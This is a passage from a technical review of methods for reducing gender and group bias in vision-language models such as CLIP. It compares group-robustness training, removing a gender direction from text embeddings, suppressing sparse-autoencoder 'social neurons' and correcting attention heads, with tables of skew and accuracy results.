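| Correct-n-Contrast | Tuning | 88.5, 90.9 | 88.8, 89.9 |
| SSA | Small set, for training and tuning | 89.0, 92.2 | 89.8, 92.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | Small set, for training and tuning | 92.9, 94.2 | 88.3, 91.3 |
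| Group DRO | All training photographs, and tuning | 91.4, 93.5 | 88.9, 92.9 |

Inferring the groups worked nearly as well as labelling them, but every corrected model in the table still relied on some group labels. JTT and Correct-n-Contrast use a labelled set to choose their settings. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) likewise selects the final version of every method by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. A newer method in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) trains without group labels and performs nearly as well as last-layer retraining.

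Errors in the inferred groups can greatly affect how well a correction works. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared corrections that used true group labels with the same corrections using automatically generated labels. For one correction, the results sometimes differed by more than 10 percentage points. Some of the sets used to choose between models contained only two examples of each rare group, which made the choice unreliable. A small collection of workplace images could easily contain too few female mechanics to choose reliably between models.

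### Removing a gender direction from CLIP

Few developers can afford to retrain a large vision-language model, so many corrections change its numbers after training. In CLIP, the position of a caption or image in the shared space is a list of numbers called an embedding. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) finds a gender direction in that space from prompts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", then removes it from the embeddings of other prompts. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

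corrected embedding = t − (t · d) d

Here t is the prompt's embedding and d is the gender direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product t · d measures how strongly the prompt is associated with one gender.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, the first for gender and the second for how strongly something suggests business. The prompt "a photo of a CEO" is (0.6, 0.8), a man's picture is (0.5, 0.7) and a woman's is (−0.5, 0.5). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives the man's picture a score of 0.86 and the woman's 0.10. Removing the gender direction from the prompt changes it to (0, 0.8), and the scores become 0.56 and 0.40. The man's picture still ranks higher because it contains more business cues, such as a suit or an office.

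The method needs no training photographs or gender labels, but it depends on the chosen prompts. According to the paper, directions found from prompts alone can be unstable and noisy, so the method includes a calibration step.

An, Jang and colleagues (2026) compare this correction with several others, including their own, in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*. They search a gender-balanced set of face pictures using different kinds of prompt and report MaxSkew over the top 1,000 results, multiplied by 100.

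| Version of CLIP | Occupations | Activities | Adjectives | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 33.7 | 19.5 | 22.9 | 33.8 |
| Gender direction removed from text | 37.4 | 15.0 | 15.4 | 52.0 |
| Correction recalculated for each query (Bend-VLM) | 10.2 | 9.8 | 10.8 | 9.1 |
| "Social neurons" suppressed in images | 21.5 | 20.0 | 14.2 | 18.3 |
| "Social neurons" suppressed in text | 16.2 | 14.2 | 7.1 | 8.1 |

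Removing the gender direction reduced the skew for adjectives and activities but increased it for occupations, so testing the correction only on adjectives would have missed the increase. A score of 33.7 means that one gender made up about 70% of the results, and a score of 37.4 means about 73%. For stereotype prompts, the corresponding share rose from about 70% to 84%.

The method is probably limited by changing only the text. *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024) points out that the method cannot correct bias that arises in the image encoder or in the part of a captioning model that generates the text.

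### Suppressing "social neurons"

The last two rows of the table show An and colleagues' own method. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's features as a much longer list in which most entries are zero, then rebuilds the original features from that list. The aim is for each entry to stand for one recognisable thing. The correction works as follows:

1. The team trains the autoencoder on face pictures or captions, without gender labels.
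2. Using labelled examples, they look for entries that are active for at least 90% of one group and do not meet that threshold for any other. They call these entries social neurons.
3. When the model runs, they set the strongest social neuron for each group to zero and rebuild the features.
4. They mix the rebuilt features with the originals, usually 60% to 40%.

For occupations, suppressing the neurons in text halved CLIP's skew, although Bend-VLM reduced it further.

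The image results give less support to the idea that gender neurons cause the skew. With the 60–40 mix, suppressing the gender neurons gave a gender skew of 13.9 and suppressing randomly chosen entries gave 14.1, compared with an unmodified score of 18.8 in the paper's test of different mixes. Almost all of the reduction therefore seems to come from passing the features through the autoencoder, which blurs many details. Targeting made more difference for race, where the skew was 55.8 with the race neurons suppressed and 61.0 with random entries suppressed.

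Stronger corrections also damage the model's other abilities. On a simple test with ten kinds of object, correcting the image features lowered CLIP's accuracy from 99.5% to 97.5% with the usual mix of original and rebuilt features, and to 59.1% with only the rebuilt ones. Zhang et al. (2025), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, trace such losses to correcting images and text by different amounts, which weakens the match between them. Their method aligns the image and text biases before removing both.

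### Other prompts, tasks and models

A correction that works for one set of questions may leave bias in place for another. An and colleagues' text correction reduced the skew for activities in one version of CLIP but raised it from 23.2 to 26.9 in a larger version. The supplement to *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) reports tests on two further image collections. The skew for occupations fell from 19.9 to 13.3 in one, but only from 22.4 to 19.5 in the other.

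The same supplement covers models that answer questions. For LLaVA-1.5, men and women received significantly different answers on 35% of the occupation questions before correction and 32.5% afterwards. Using only the rebuilt features lowered this to 22.5%, but the model's score on a general test fell by a fifth. InternVL2 improved more, with 40% to 50% fewer such differences at the usual mix of features, but its reasoning score fell by about a tenth.

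Bias can return after a correction because information about gender stays in the model. A classifier could predict gender with 95.9% accuracy from CLIP's original image features and with 95.2% accuracy from the corrected ones. The correction changed how the features matched certain prompts, but a developer who trained a job classifier on the corrected features could reintroduce the stereotype.

The best component to correct also differs between models. In *Freeze and Reveal* (2025), retraining only CLIP's image encoder reduced the gap in accuracy between men and women to 0.00 in one setting, compared with 0.05 for the text encoder. In a harder setting, the gaps were 0.08 for the image encoder and 0.17 for the text encoder. In PaliGemma 2, the text side was the main source of bias.

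Even within one model, which layers have the most effect can depend on how the question is worded. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* reports that replacing activations in InstructBLIP had the most effect in the language layers when the question named an occupation, and in the image layers when it did not. A developer who chose which layer to correct using one kind of question might choose the wrong layer for the other kind.

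### Trials on people at work

Most of these methods have trials on people or on altered scenes, but seldom on both together.

| Method | Tests on people | Tests on occupations | Tests on unusual scenes or context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion and confidence penalties | Captions of men and women | None | None |
| Separating objects from context | None on gender | None | Objects |
| Group DRO | Hair colour | None | Birds |
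| Last-layer retraining | Hair colour | None | Birds and ImageNet objects |
| JTT and similar methods | Hair colour | None | Birds |
| Removing a gender direction | Faces | Search prompts | Birds |
| Suppressing social neurons | Faces | Search prompts and questions | None |
| Correcting attention heads | Generated workers | 177 occupations | Birds and other animals |

Researchers still use mostly the same tests. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses birds, celebrity faces, skin lesions and handwritten digits. An and colleagues' search test uses closely cropped pictures of faces, which show whether a correction weakens the link between faces and jobs but include almost no rooms.

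The method in the table's last row comes closest to covering both problems. CLIP's image embedding is largely a sum of contributions from its attention heads, which are the parallel attention calculations in each transformer layer. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examines images in which the misleading cue points to the wrong answer, such as water birds on land. It compares each head's contribution when CLIP gets these images wrong with its contribution when CLIP gets them right. Heads that matter more in the wrong answers probably carry the misleading cue, so the method replaces each one's output with its average over the dataset. It also strengthens the heads that carry evidence about the correct label.

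The method normally needs group labels to find the heads, but one version uses CLIP's predictions instead. Yeo and colleagues report a gain of more than 50% in worst-group accuracy over other corrections that need no training.

They also tested whether a correction carries over to new cases. They took the background heads they had found using birds and tested them on photographs of other animals. For jobs, they used generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations, chose the heads using 25 of them, and measured the accuracy gap between men and women on the other 152. But the background tests contained no people, and the job tests did not separate the effect of the worker from that of the room, which the crossed design described earlier would do.
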